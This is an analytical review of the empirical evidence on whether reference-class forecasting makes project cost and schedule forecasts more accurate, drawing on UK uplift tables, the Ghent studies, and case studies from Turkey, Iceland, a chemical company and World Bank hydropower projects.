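# Does reference-class forecasting make project forecasts more accurate? The empirical tests

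## How the method works and what a test must measure

Reference-class forecasting (RCF) is a method for correcting the cost or time estimate of a new project. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how far each original estimate missed, and adjusts the new estimate by the pattern of those misses. The finished projects form the reference class, and the percentage added to the new estimate is the uplift. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar then at Aalborg University in Denmark, later turned it into a procedure for transport projects, which the UK government adopted in 2004. Researchers have tested whether the corrected forecasts come closer to the outcome than conventional ones by applying the method retrospectively to finished projects, running experiments on people who make forecasts, and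 following agencies that adopted the method.

The method is meant to correct what Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when their own earlier plans have failed. Planners typically take what is now called the inside view, thinking through the parts of the project in front of them. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large, and people are bad at judging that combined chance by intuition. Planners who take the outside view set aside the project's particulars and look at how similar projects usually turn out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum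 in Israel, whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams, he recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years, and the team itself went on to take eight years.

### From finished projects to an uplift

The first step is to choose the reference class. According to Flyvbjerg, it must be broad enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough that its projects are comparable to the one being forecast. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) sets a minimum of 20 projects per class. It also uses significance tests to decide which project types to pool. Bridges and tunnels share a class because their cost overruns did not differ detectably (p = 0.40).

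Next the forecaster computes each project's error:

cost overrun = (actual cost ÷ estimated cost) − 1

A project with an estimate of £200m and a final cost of £250m has an overrun of 25%. Both figures must be at the same price level, and the estimate must exclude any allowance for risk. Expressing overruns as percentages makes projects comparable. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that development projects in different technologies may have very different costs, but the realism of their planning can still be compared.

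The forecaster then sorts the overruns from smallest to largest and records the share of projects at or below each value, which gives the cumulative distribution. In the UK government's class of 355 rail projects, half overran by 19% or less and 80% overran by 60% or less.

The last step is to decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and read the uplift off the curve. For a rail project with a base estimate of £100m, the P50 budget (which should be enough in 50% of cases) is £119m, and the P80 budget (enough in 80%) is £160m. Flyvbjerg recommended the 50th percentile for investors with many projects, where a saving on one can pay for an overrun on another, and the 80th or higher for a project that can't rely on savings elsewhere.

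The procedure is simple, but the answer depends heavily on the class, as three versions of the rail figures show.

| Reference class | Projects | P50 budget on £100m | P80 budget on £100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg, uplifts of 2004 | 46 | £140m | £157m |
| UK government, worldwide, 2020 | 355 | £119m | £160m |
| UK government, UK only, 2020 | 18 | £112m | £168m |

Between 2004 and 2020, the P50 uplift for rail fell by more than half, while the P80 uplift barely changed. Any test result therefore reflects both the method and the particular reference class used.

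The uplift also depends on the stage of the estimate. The figures above apply at the full business case, when a government decides to build. For the earliest business case, the 2020 rail uplift is still 19% at P50 but rises to 121% at P80. The P80 uplifts for roads, fixed links, buildings and rolling stock rise by the same 61 percentage points, which suggests the analysts applied one common adjustment rather than measuring early estimates separately for each type.

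### Scoring the forecasts

A P80 budget should be higher than the final cost of most projects. Four in five rail projects should cost less than the £160m budget, and the median project should cost £119m, which is £41m below it. Scoring the budget by its closeness to the final cost penalises the margin that makes it a P80 budget. Closeness is a fair standard for a P50 forecast, but a P80 budget should be judged on calibration, meaning whether budgets set at a stated probability are sufficient about that often.

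Kahneman and Tversky explained calibration by counting surprises, their term for outcomes that fall outside a forecaster's range. If the ranges should contain the true value 98% of the time, about 2% of outcomes should be surprises, but in the studies they cited, the share was typically above 25%. Budgets can be tested the same way. Out of 100 projects with P80 budgets, about 20 should overrun. If only five do, the budgets are too generous, and if 40 do, they are too tight.

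Such a count needs many projects. If 20 projects have perfectly calibrated P80 budgets and their overruns are independent, between two and six of them will go over budget about 84% of the time. An observed overrun rate of 10% or 30% is therefore compatible with a method that works as intended.

Researchers use several measures of how close forecasts come to actual outcomes, and these can lead to different conclusions. Bias is the average error with the signs kept, so an error of 20% too low and another of 20% too high cancel out. Spread is how widely the errors scatter around that average. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, so it combines bias and spread. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is calculated the same way, but each error is first divided by the actual cost. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average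 squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

### What a single uplift can change

Suppose two projects are each estimated at £100m. One costs £100m and the other £140m, so their actual-to-estimate ratios are 1.0 and 1.4 and their average overrun is 20%. Adding a 20% uplift to both estimates gives two forecasts of £120m.

| Measure | Original estimates | After a 20% uplift |
|---|---|---|
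| Errors (actual ÷ forecast − 1) | 0% and +40% | −17% and +17% |
| Bias | +20% | 0% |
| MAE | £20m | £20m |
| RMSE | £28m | £20m |
| MAPE | 14% | 17% |

The uplift removes the bias but leaves the relative spread unchanged, because it divides both ratios by 1.2 and the larger is still 1.4 times the smaller. It contains no information about which of the two projects will go wrong. The RMSE improves, the MAE stays the same and the MAPE gets worse, since overestimating the cheaper project's cost by £20m is a larger percentage error than underestimating the more expensive one's by the same amount. A study's verdict on accuracy can therefore depend on which measure it uses.

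The gain is much clearer where bias is large and spread is small. With ratios of 1.4 and 1.6, a 50% uplift cuts the MAE from £50m to £10m. With ratios of 0.8 and 1.2, there is no bias, so the P50 uplift is zero and the MAE does not change.

In real reference classes, a few very large overruns pull the mean above the median. The 355 rail projects have a median overrun of 19% but a mean of 30%, even after the analysts trimmed the extremes. If the projects were all the same size, an agency that gave each one a P50 budget would still overspend by about 9% in total (1.30 ÷ 1.19). The UK government report therefore recommends the trimmed mean for economic appraisal.

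Kahneman and Tversky originally proposed moving each estimate towards the class average by an amount that depended on how predictable such outcomes are. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts to a predictability of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. This correction keeps part of the expert's knowledge of the individual case. Flyvbjerg's three steps don't measure predictability, and they apply the same percentage uplift to every project in the class unless its managers can show that they estimate better or worse than their peers. Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedures as suggestions for better practice and said that nobody had yet evaluated them systematically.

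Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, describe a further limit of a uniform uplift. If every candidate project's estimated cost rises by the same percentage, the ranking doesn't change, and a government that builds a fixed number of projects will build the same ones. The uplift improves only the estimate of the total cost. They also showed that overruns can occur without optimism or dishonesty. Suppose the estimates for all candidates are right on average, with some too high and others too low. A government that favours projects that look cheap will pick more of those with estimates that are too low, so the chosen projects will overrun on average. The uplift still works, because the reference class also consists of chosen projects. But the bias grows as selection gets stricter, so an uplift calculated from a period of lenient selection would be too small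 for a period of stricter selection.

### The rival methods

The most common alternative is a fixed contingency, a customary percentage added for risk, often 10%. This is also a single uplift, and RCF differs only in taking the number from data. RCF can therefore do better at P50 only where the typical overrun is well above or below the customary figure.

Monte Carlo simulation builds a forecast from the project's parts. A computer draws a time and a cost for each activity from assumed distributions, adds them up, and repeats this many times to get a distribution for the whole project. Batselier and Vanhoucke, whose 2016 study at Ghent University is the best-known comparison of these methods, considered this only a "semi outside view" because the project manager still makes assumptions about the distributions. Risk-based estimating (RBE) also runs a simulation, but it gives each cost component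 its own risk distribution, informed by the performance of earlier projects.

Earned value management (EVM) forecasts a project's final cost from the work done and the money spent so far, so it applies only once work has begun. For example, a project with a £100m budget might be half complete after spending £60m. The forecast is then £110m if the remaining work goes to plan, or £120m if overspending continues at the same rate. Because an EVM forecast can use information that was not available when the forecaster set the RCF uplift, a comparison of the two methods means little unless we know how far along the projects were.

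### Tests, demonstrations and who produced them

By definition, 80% of the projects in a reference class stay within that class's own P80 uplift, so checking an uplift against the projects that produced it can't show whether the method forecasts accurately. A proper back-test applies the method to finished projects that the forecaster left out of the reference class, as if their outcomes were unknown. Bayram and Al-Jibouri did this with 420 public buildings in Turkey, deriving the uplifts from 75% of the records and testing them on the other 25%.

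Many publications on RCF compute an uplift but don't test whether it makes forecasts more accurate. One of them, Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper, describes the first practical use of the British uplifts, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255m. The engineering firm Ove Arup calculated a P50 budget of £357m and a P80 budget of £400m, and judged the promoter's total of about £320m optimistic. The line had not yet been built, so there was no outcome to compare with the forecast.

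Similarly, Koch and Søndergaard (2010) concluded from nine earlier offshore wind farms that the London Array wind farm would be much more likely to finish on time and on budget with 15% more money and 30% more time. The UK government report lists this among its evidence for reference-class forecasting. But a bigger budget is always easier to keep to, however the increase was chosen, so the finding does not show that 15% was the right number.

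The literature is small. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) searched two large academic databases, followed up citations, and ended with 61 articles published between 2001 and 2025, 74% of them since 2015. Only some of these compare forecasts with outcomes; others apply the method to a single project or propose a new hybrid. Cantarelli and colleagues judged the findings favourable overall but mixed, and noted that studies in which a version of RCF is most accurate typically cover few projects or a narrow field. They called for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, using measures such as the MAE and the MAPE.

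The UK government report of 2020 is more confident, stating that RCF has a record of more accurate forecasts than conventional methods, though it expects the best results from combining RCF with bottom-up methods such as RBE. The Department for Transport commissioned the work from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that has a direct interest in the answer because it sells reference-class forecasts. The firm's brochure names Flyvbjerg as co-founder and executive chairman, and Saïd Business School's profile page, *Bent Flyvbjerg*, also lists him as its chairman. The data also originate with Flyvbjerg, since the firm's database absorbed the one he had built and used for the 2004 uplifts.

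These ties are a reason for caution about the report's overall verdict and its choice of what counts as support. They do not by themselves discredit the individual studies, none of which has Flyvbjerg as an author. The 2025 review has looser ties. Cantarelli was once a research fellow at Saïd Business School and has published on cost overruns with Flyvbjerg, while one of her co-authors, Jeffrey Pinto, has published criticism of the method.

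## The Ghent University tests and the choice of reference class

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016), a Ghent University study, compared reference-class forecasting (RCF) with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management (EVM). RCF performed best in forecasting both cost and time. Later work at Ghent combined RCF with EVM and examined which finished projects a forecaster should treat as similar to a new one.

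### The 2016 comparison

The comparison formed part of Batselier's doctoral dissertation, *Empirical evaluation of existing and novel approaches for project forecasting and control* (2016), which began with a new database of real projects. Batselier described each project on a standard card and devised two measures of how authentic its data were. The database held 51 projects, mostly in construction, when Batselier and Vanhoucke (2015) used it for *Empirical Evaluation of Earned Value Management Forecasting Accuracy for Time and Cost*. EVM could give highly accurate forecasts on these projects, so RCF was compared with a strong method. Vanhoucke had been publishing on EVM since 2006, so the two researchers are unlikely to have biased the comparison against it.

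According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Batselier and Vanhoucke built four reference classes. The broadest contained construction projects in general, and the most specific contained only office finishing works, the interior work done after a building's structure is up. They scored the methods on accuracy, stability (how little a forecast changes while the project runs) and timeliness (how accurate the forecasts are at different stages of the project). RCF performed best on all three, but only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the new project.

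It is unclear how many projects they forecast. The abstract mentions only "real-life project data". Cantarelli and colleagues describe data from one construction project and label the study "single-case", but they give the same label to Bayram and Al-Jibouri's study of 420 Turkish buildings, and their summary table refers to "sample construction projects" in the plural. Neither the abstract nor the review includes error figures, so it is also unclear how much more accurate RCF was.

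The number matters because RCF could easily come closest on a single project by luck. Suppose a forecaster makes six equally good forecasts of one project's cost: four from RCF with different classes, one from Monte Carlo simulation and one from EVM. If their errors were independent, an RCF forecast would come closest two times out of three. Nested classes share many of their projects, so their forecasts would tend to be similar, and the chance would be between one in three and two in three.

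It is also unclear whether anyone could have picked the best class in advance. The four classes can be ordered from broad to narrow without knowing the outcomes, and a forecaster could reasonably have chosen the narrowest. But the condition that a class must be "similar enough" is harder to apply, and neither the abstract nor the review mentions a threshold set beforehand. If researchers decide which class was similar enough by seeing which one forecast well, the condition is true by definition and doesn't help a planner whose project has yet to start. The result would then show that one class forecast best, but not that a planner would have chosen it.

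Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, objects to this kind of test altogether. Back-tests cover only projects that somebody approved, funded and finished, whereas RCF is meant to counter optimism and misrepresentation about an uncertain future. The point about unfinished projects is fair, since a back-test would leave out the teams that gave up in Kahneman's curriculum example. Still, if the forecaster uses only information available at the time, a back-test can show which forecast came closer to the outcome, but not whether planners would accept the correction or change their estimates in response to it.

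### How the scoring favours a fixed forecast

RCF produces one forecast before the project starts and keeps it to the end, while EVM recalculates as the work proceeds. Cantarelli and colleagues attribute RCF's greater stability to this difference. RCF would therefore have scored better than EVM on stability regardless of the data, as would any other number fixed at the start, even an arbitrary one.

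Stability has some value, since managers find it hard to act on a forecast that swings from month to month. But a forecast should change when the project changes. If a contractor goes bankrupt halfway through, an EVM forecast can include the extra cost once it appears in the accounts, which the original RCF forecast cannot do.

Timeliness is a more informative measure, because a fixed forecast scores well on it only if it is close to the outcome. Even so, the result depends on how the researcher weights the stages. Suppose an office refit ends up costing €1.04m, and the two methods gave these forecasts along the way:

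| Work done | RCF forecast | RCF error | EVM forecast | EVM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €1.10m | 6% | €1.25m | 20% |
| 50% | €1.10m | 6% | €1.15m | 11% |
| 75% | €1.10m | 6% | €1.05m | 1% |
| Average | | 6% | | 11% |

RCF has the lower average error, but EVM is the better choice for a manager who needs a forecast for the last quarter of the work. The early stages arguably deserve more weight, because managers still have time to correct the project's course. Cantarelli and colleagues make this argument when they report that RCF clearly outperformed EVM on timeliness.

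The comparison with Monte Carlo simulation is fairer, since both methods can forecast before work begins. RCF was the more accurate of the two, and that result is more relevant to someone setting a budget.

### Whether the original estimates were optimistic

Batselier and Vanhoucke found no sign of optimism bias in the original estimates. According to a review by Cantarelli and colleagues, they attributed the projects' underperformance to strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. The reviewers object that ruling out optimism bias does not establish strategic misrepresentation. They also cite the study among those that found estimators could be too pessimistic.

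If estimates for office finishing works were about right on average, the RCF forecast would be close to the original estimate, and RCF could beat EVM and Monte Carlo simulation simply because that estimate was good. A comparison with the uncorrected estimate would show whether this happened, but neither the abstract nor the review reports one.

### Adding RCF to progress data

A year later, in *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2017) stopped treating RCF and EVM as competing methods. They developed the XSM, a version of EVM that uses exponential smoothing, which averages a series of figures so that recent ones count for more than older ones.

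In the earlier example, a project with a £100m budget is half complete after spending £60m. Suppose the first quarter of the work cost £25m, as planned, and the second quarter cost £35m, or 1.4 times the plan. A forecaster who gives the latest figure a weight of 0.3 expects the remaining work to cost 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.12 times the plan. The forecast for the whole project is then £60m + 1.12 × £50m = £116m. A weight of zero gives £110m, which assumes the rest goes to plan, and a weight of one gives £130m, which assumes the latest overspending continues. The manager can change the weight during the project, for example after taking steps to stop the overspending.

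On 23 real projects, the XSM's forecasts of both time and cost were considerably better overall than those of the most accurate earlier methods, and they were especially good when Batselier and Vanhoucke built RCF into the XSM. This suggests that finished projects contain useful information that a running project's own progress data lack.

The 2017 result is for a larger method that included RCF, so it is not further evidence that RCF performs better on its own. In the summary table of their 2025 review, Cantarelli and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with showing that RCF beat EVM and Monte Carlo simulation on accuracy, stability and timeliness, but in the text they credit the 2016 paper. The 2017 abstract supports only the claim about the combined method. Vanhoucke (2023), summarising three Ghent studies in a chapter of *The Illusion of Control*, likewise recommends using RCF together with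 methods that track a project in progress.

### Which projects count as similar

The 2016 study concluded that success depends on similarity but did not explain how a planner should judge it. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers to address this question. Their conference abstract, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, gives more detail and preliminary results.

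The managers, who worked in Belgium and Italy, ranked project properties, such as industry, size and nationality, by how well they identified similar projects. Servranckx and colleagues used the six highest-ranked properties from the interviews. They argued that earlier researchers had often adopted properties from other studies without checking them, or had left the choice to the project manager, which risks bringing the inside view back in. A general ranking also makes it harder to choose a class for a particular project merely because that class happens to give the right answer.

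The managers also supplied data on 52 finished projects. Servranckx and colleagues sorted these into classes using different numbers and combinations of the six properties, and measured how much the resulting uplifts improved the original forecasts. For the journal article, they used cross-validation, calculating the uplift from some of the projects and testing it on others. They also assessed accuracy within and between classes. Sorting projects is only useful if a project's own class gives a better uplift than another class would, so projects should resemble others in their class and differ from those outside it.

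The table shows the average improvements reported in the conference abstract, in percentage points. A minus sign means the forecasts got worse. In two of the columns, the uplift also allowed for the variance of the errors in the class. The column of possible classes is a separate calculation that assumes each property has three levels (low, medium and high), as in the abstract's diagram of the method.

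| Properties used | Possible classes | Time | Cost | Time, with variance | Cost, with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.24 | 1.13 | −9.15 | −7.37 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.45 | 1.20 | −7.75 | −5.78 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.56 | 2.65 | −7.46 | −4.67 |
| 4 | 81 | 4.12 | 3.52 | −5.97 | −2.63 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.89 | 3.82 | −4.21 | −2.02 |
| 6 | 729 | 6.56 | 3.15 | −3.60 | −1.86 |
| Average | | 4.30 | 2.58 | −6.36 | −4.06 |

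Without the variance, RCF improved the forecasts at every number of properties, and the gains roughly tripled between one property and five. A single uplift applied to all 52 projects could not produce that rise, so the rise is evidence that similarity matters. It is harder to judge how much the gains are worth, because the abstract does not include the original errors. An improvement of 4.30 points would be large if the original forecasts missed by 10% on average and modest if they missed by 40%. The table also has no row for a single class of all 52 projects, which would help separate the benefit of sorting from the benefit of adding any uplift.

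The small drop at six properties is weak evidence that five is the best number, because the last row rests on a single combination, compared with six possible combinations of five properties. In the abstract, Servranckx and colleagues wrote both that an optimal number exists and that more properties generally improve the results. In the journal article, they reported that accuracy also depends on which properties the forecaster combines and how these interact.

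The classes must have become very small. Six properties with two levels each give 64 possible classes for 52 projects, and with three levels each they give 729. Many projects would share a class with only one or two others, or with none. It is unclear from the abstract what happened to projects without a match. If they dropped out of the test, the later rows would cover fewer and probably more typical projects, which could explain part of the rise in gains.

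Allowing for variance made the forecasts worse in every row. Servranckx and colleagues suggested that it overcorrected and made the forecasts too pessimistic, and they called for more research. If the allowance works as a margin for risk, as in a P80 budget, lower accuracy is expected, and calibration would be the fairer test.

The two sets of columns also provide a rough check on whether narrower classes were more uniform. If they were, the variance would shrink and allowing for it would worsen the results less. The gap between the results with and without variance falls for cost, from 8.5 points when projects are matched on one property to 5.0 when they are matched on six, but stays between 10 and 11.4 points for time. More closely matched projects may therefore have had more similar cost errors but not more similar delays, although variances calculated from such small classes are unreliable.

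### The trade-off between similarity and class size

Servranckx and colleagues say in the journal abstract that using more properties makes the forecasts more accurate but shrinks the classes, which makes the results less reliable. For example, a class of all road projects provides plenty of data, but its overruns may vary widely. A class of rural two-lane roads built by one agency would be more uniform but might contain only four projects.

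A simple formula shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the new project belongs to the class, the overruns are independent, and the forecaster uses the class's average overrun as the uplift. Then:

typical error = spread × √(1 + 1/n)

The spread is the standard deviation of the overruns in the class, and n is the number of projects in it. The 1 under the root accounts for the unpredictability of the new project, and 1/n accounts for the uncertainty in the class average.

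With a class of 50 projects and a spread of 30 percentage points, the typical error is 30.3 points. Narrowing the class to five projects with a spread of 20 points reduces the error to 21.9 points, but using a single project from a class with a spread of 18 points raises it again to 25.5. A small class can therefore give a smaller error than a large one if it is more uniform. Even a class of two does better than a class of 50 if its spread is at least 18% smaller. This fits the Ghent figures, where gains kept rising long after the classes must have become tiny. But two projects are far too few to estimate the spread of their class, so the planner has to assume that it is more uniform.

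Small classes are much less suitable for a P80 budget, which depends on the upper end of the distribution. In a class of five projects, there is a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that all five overran by less than the true P80 level. Even a budget based on the worst overrun in the class would then be too low. With 20 projects, the UK government's minimum, the chance is about 1%. The Ghent results thus support narrow classes for predicting the most likely cost or duration, but not for setting a budget that should hold in 80% of cases.

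The choice of properties matters as well as their number. Cantarelli and colleagues question whether industry labels such as "rail" or "dams" are the right basis for a class, and suggest that structural complexity might also be needed. Regrouping US transit projects by features such as track length and number of stations changed their uplifts, according to *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026), a post on ProjectManagement.com.

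## Replays of past projects in other countries and industries

The largest test of RCF on held-out projects used Turkish public buildings. *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects’ Costs* (2016) covers 420 finished buildings. Savaş Bayram and Saad Al-Jibouri fitted their forecasting models to 316 of them and tested the forecasts on the other 104. RCF was among the most accurate methods. Studies of Icelandic roads, a chemical company and World Bank dams were less favourable to RCF.

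### Turkish public buildings

Bayram and Al-Jibouri started from three kinds of estimate. A unit-area estimate multiplies a building's floor area by an official rate per square metre, so a planner can make one before there is a design. A detailed estimate adds up the labour, machinery and materials at listed prices, which requires a finished design. The contract sum is the price agreed with the contractor. Bayram and Al-Jibouri compared reference-class forecasting (RCF), regression, two types of neural network (a multilayer perceptron and a radial basis function network) and a grid partitioning algorithm.

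RCF and regression generally came closest to the final costs. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, RCF did best with unit-area estimates, while simple linear regression and the radial basis function network did better with detailed estimates. Neither their review nor the study's abstract includes the size of the errors, so it is unclear how large RCF's lead was at the early stage.

Figures for the uncorrected estimates help explain the ranking. Bayram, Öcal and colleagues (2016), in *Yapım Maliyeti Tahmininde Birim Fiyat Yöntemi*, compared unit-area and detailed estimates with the final costs of 420 public projects, apparently the same ones. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in cost that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The last row is a separate calculation, from their published statistics, of the lowest RMSE that any straight-line correction could have achieved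 on these projects.

| Measure | Unit-area estimates | Detailed estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Total estimate compared with total cost | 8% too high | 32% too high |
| MAPE | 53.2% | 52.3% |
| R² | 0.886 | 0.957 |
| RMSE | 854,000 lira | 738,000 lira |
| RMSE after the best straight-line correction | 849,000 lira | 524,000 lira |

The detailed estimates were further from the final costs in total, but they varied more closely with those costs from building to building, so regression could cut their RMSE by up to 29%. Regression could barely improve the unit-area estimates, which are the same for any two buildings with equal floor area and the same official category, however different their designs. Regression was therefore a much weaker alternative to RCF at the early stage.

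The error in the detailed estimates also depended on project size. On Bayram and colleagues' trend line, the estimate was about 34% too high for a building that cost 1 million lira and about 13% too high for one that cost 10 million. Regression can correct these two estimates by different percentages, whereas RCF corrects both by the same percentage unless the forecaster puts the buildings in separate classes.

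The unit-area estimates rely partly on hindsight. Bayram and colleagues calculated them after the projects finished, by averaging the official rates for the years each project started and finished. A planner at the start would not have known the later rate. If Bayram and Al-Jibouri used the same figures, their ranking of the methods is still fair, since every method began with the same estimates, but the forecasts probably look more accurate than a planner's would have been.

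Contract sums had less bias to remove. In *Application of Reference Class Forecasting in Turkish Public Construction Projects*, Bayram and Al-Jibouri (2016) derived a P50 uplift of only 4% and a P90 uplift of 44%. They reported that 65% of the test projects needed only the 4% uplift and 5% needed the 44% uplift. If this means that 65% of the P50 budgets and 95% of the P90 budgets were sufficient, both sets were somewhat too generous. With about 104 test projects, chance would rarely produce the 15-point gap at P50 but could easily produce the five-point gap at P90.

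In *Cost forecasting using RCF* (2018), the same two researchers studied 369 Turkish public buildings and held out a random 14%, or about 52 projects. Both unit-area and detailed estimates could be too high or too low, so the correction sometimes lowered them. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the correction made the forecasts considerably more accurate, and that before it was applied, the detailed estimates were no better than the unit-area ones. This result is only partly independent support, since it comes from the same researchers and the same kind of building.

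A random split also hides changes in bias over time. Among the 420 projects, the detailed estimates for 2004 were 91% too high in total, compared with 21% for 2007. A forecaster in 2006 who used the projects from 2003 and 2004 as the reference class would have cut new estimates by 41%, because those earlier projects cost that much less in total than their detailed estimates. That cut would have changed the total for 2006 and 2007 from 23% too high to 28% too low. A random split avoids this problem only because it puts projects from the same years in both the reference class and the test group, which a real forecaster can't do.

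Bayram and Al-Jibouri's *İnşaat Proje Süresi Tahmininde Referans Sınıf Tahmin Yöntemi* (2018) also applied RCF to construction times, using 643 public buildings in Turkey. Contract durations were generally too short. Government buildings, which had the largest average floor area, needed smaller uplifts than other types. The abstract doesn't mention testing the forecasts on held-out projects, so the study is better evidence that delays were common than that RCF predicted them well.

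### Icelandic roads

In *Reference Class Forecasting in Icelandic Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Fridgeirsson (2016) found little bias for an uplift to remove from the Icelandic Road Administration's cost estimates. He split 80 projects completed between 2007 and 2011 into 110 segments and formed two reference classes from them, one of 65 roads and one of 11 bridges and underpasses. The roads cost 6% more on average than the agency had estimated, and he concluded that there was "no urgent need" to adopt RCF.

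The agency already used past data, pricing its plans at the average of contractors' unit prices over the previous three or four years. Contractors' plans for the same 65 roads were much more optimistic.

| Road estimates | Agency | Winning contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Average overrun | 6% | 27% |
| Standard deviation of overruns | 23.7 points | 21.3 points |
| P50 uplift | 5% | 23% |
| P80 uplift | 20% | 44% |

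According to a rough calculation from these figures, adding the average overrun to every estimate would reduce the RMSE, measured as a percentage of the original estimate, by about 3% for the agency and 38% for the contractors. These reductions are best cases, because Fridgeirsson derived the uplifts from all the projects in each class and did not test them on others.

His conclusion also applies mainly to an agency that can offset overruns on some roads with savings on others. The costs of individual roads ranged from 36% under the agency's estimate to 118% over it. A small town paying for a single road would still need an uplift of about 20% for a P80 budget, which it could reasonably estimate from past overruns. The class of bridges and underpasses provides only weak evidence, since seven of its 11 projects lacked a precise final cost.

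### A chemical company with small, varied projects

In *Stochastic Risk Assessment of Projects Carried Out in a Company*, Walczak, Majchrzak and colleagues (2016) used the chemical company's data in the order a planner would receive it. They built reference classes from projects carried out between 2012 and 2014 and applied them to those of 2015. The company sorted its projects into five groups by purpose and scope. These groups were too small for fitting probability distributions, so the researchers read the uplifts directly from the recorded overruns.

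The P50 uplift for the group that covered logistics was 10%. Walczak and colleagues' table lists 12 logistics projects for 2015. Nine of them cost less than planned, none overran by more than 7%, and on average they cost 15% less than planned. Adding 10% to each plan would have raised the MAE by 38%. They contradicted this table when they wrote that the average overrun that year was 9%, which would make the forecast almost perfect.

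The company's earlier overruns had evidently stopped. Walczak and colleagues attributed its lower spending after 2012 partly to better planning and market conditions, which a reference class of older projects could not fully reflect. The Turkish figures suggest the same danger on a larger scale.

In *Implementation of the Reference Class Forecasting Method for Projects*, a later article covering 222 projects from the same four years, Walczak and Majchrzak (2018) called RCF "completely useless" for the company's varied projects. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small groups. The 2016 paper also recommended forecasting overruns from the average of previous years, which is very close to what RCF does at P50. The main objection seems to be to the work of sorting projects into classes and fitting distributions, which may cost a small company more than it saves.

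Cantarelli and colleagues summarise this research as showing that RCF was effective for large, homogeneous projects but not for various smaller ones. Only the finding about smaller projects comes from the company's data. The 2016 paper cites earlier literature for the success with large projects.

### Nuclear decommissioning

Few reactors have been decommissioned, so forecasters have only a small reference class. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a method that Lordan-Perret and colleagues proposed in 2023 for this situation. It smooths the recorded overruns into a continuous curve, so that the small number of projects does not produce large jumps between one risk level and the next. Cantarelli and colleagues credit RCF with improving the accuracy of decommissioning forecasts.

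It then uses Wilks' formula to work out how much confidence a small sample can support. In the simplest case, this is the same calculation as for the small Ghent classes. The largest of nine overruns has an 87% chance of reaching the true P80 level, and it takes 14 projects to pass 95%. A planner can use this to judge how far to trust a cautious budget, but high confidence does not mean that the budget will be close to the final cost. The calculation also assumes that future reactors will resemble past ones.

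### Demonstrations on single projects

Several studies apply an uplift to one well-known project and report that the corrected estimate came closer to the final cost. Cantarelli and colleagues cite such studies of the Bujagali hydroelectric dam in Uganda, the Stuttgart 21 railway project in Germany and the Hangzhou Bay Bridge in China. The uplifts for the bridge came from a reference class of 30 long bridges.

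Such a result is weak evidence because almost any increase would have produced it. An uplift smaller than twice the actual overrun brings the estimate closer to the final cost. If a bridge was estimated at $100m and cost $150m, any uplift between zero and 100% would have improved the estimate. Researchers also tend to choose projects famous for their overruns, which leaves out the cases where an uplift would make the forecast worse.

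The 30 Chinese bridges could support a much better test. A researcher could leave out each bridge in turn, calculate the uplift from the other 29, and compare the average error of the uplifted estimates with that of the original estimates and of estimates with a fixed contingency added. Bridges that came in on budget would then count against the method.

### Hydropower and the decision to build

A more accurate forecast helps a government mainly if it leads to better choices. In 2022, Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan examined this using 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects built between 1975 and 2015. They asked which projects a planner using reference-class forecasting would have rejected, and what the country would have gained or lost as a result, according to Cantarelli and colleagues.

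Reference-class forecasting would have stopped some projects whose costs exceeded their benefits, but also some that were worth building. Overall, it did not improve the portfolio's economic performance.

Suppose two dams are each forecast to cost $100m and bring benefits of $150m. A 60% uplift raises each cost forecast to $160m, so the government rejects both dams. If one would have cost $120m and the other $200m, the country forgoes a net benefit of $30m and avoids a loss of $50m, which leaves it $20m better off. If the more expensive dam would have cost only $170m, the avoided loss falls to $20m and the uplift leaves the country $10m worse off.

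Here the government builds every project whose forecast benefits exceed its forecast costs, rather than a fixed number, so the uplift changes how many it builds. If the forecasts of both costs and benefits were right on average, the rejected projects should have lost money as a group. The finding that RCF brought no overall improvement therefore suggests that the uplift was too large for these dams or that the planners had understated the benefits. Jenkins and colleagues pointed to the second problem, warning that a narrow cost-benefit analysis makes a government more likely to miss projects with long-run social benefits.

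This study is more informative about decisions than a comparison of cost errors is, because it counts both the good and the bad projects that RCF would have stopped. However, all 57 dams were built, so the data can't show how RCF would have affected proposals that the World Bank or the governments turned down.

### Attempts to improve on plain RCF

Plain RCF gives every project in the class equal weight. Several researchers have tried to use more information about the new project, which could reduce the spread of the errors as well as the bias.

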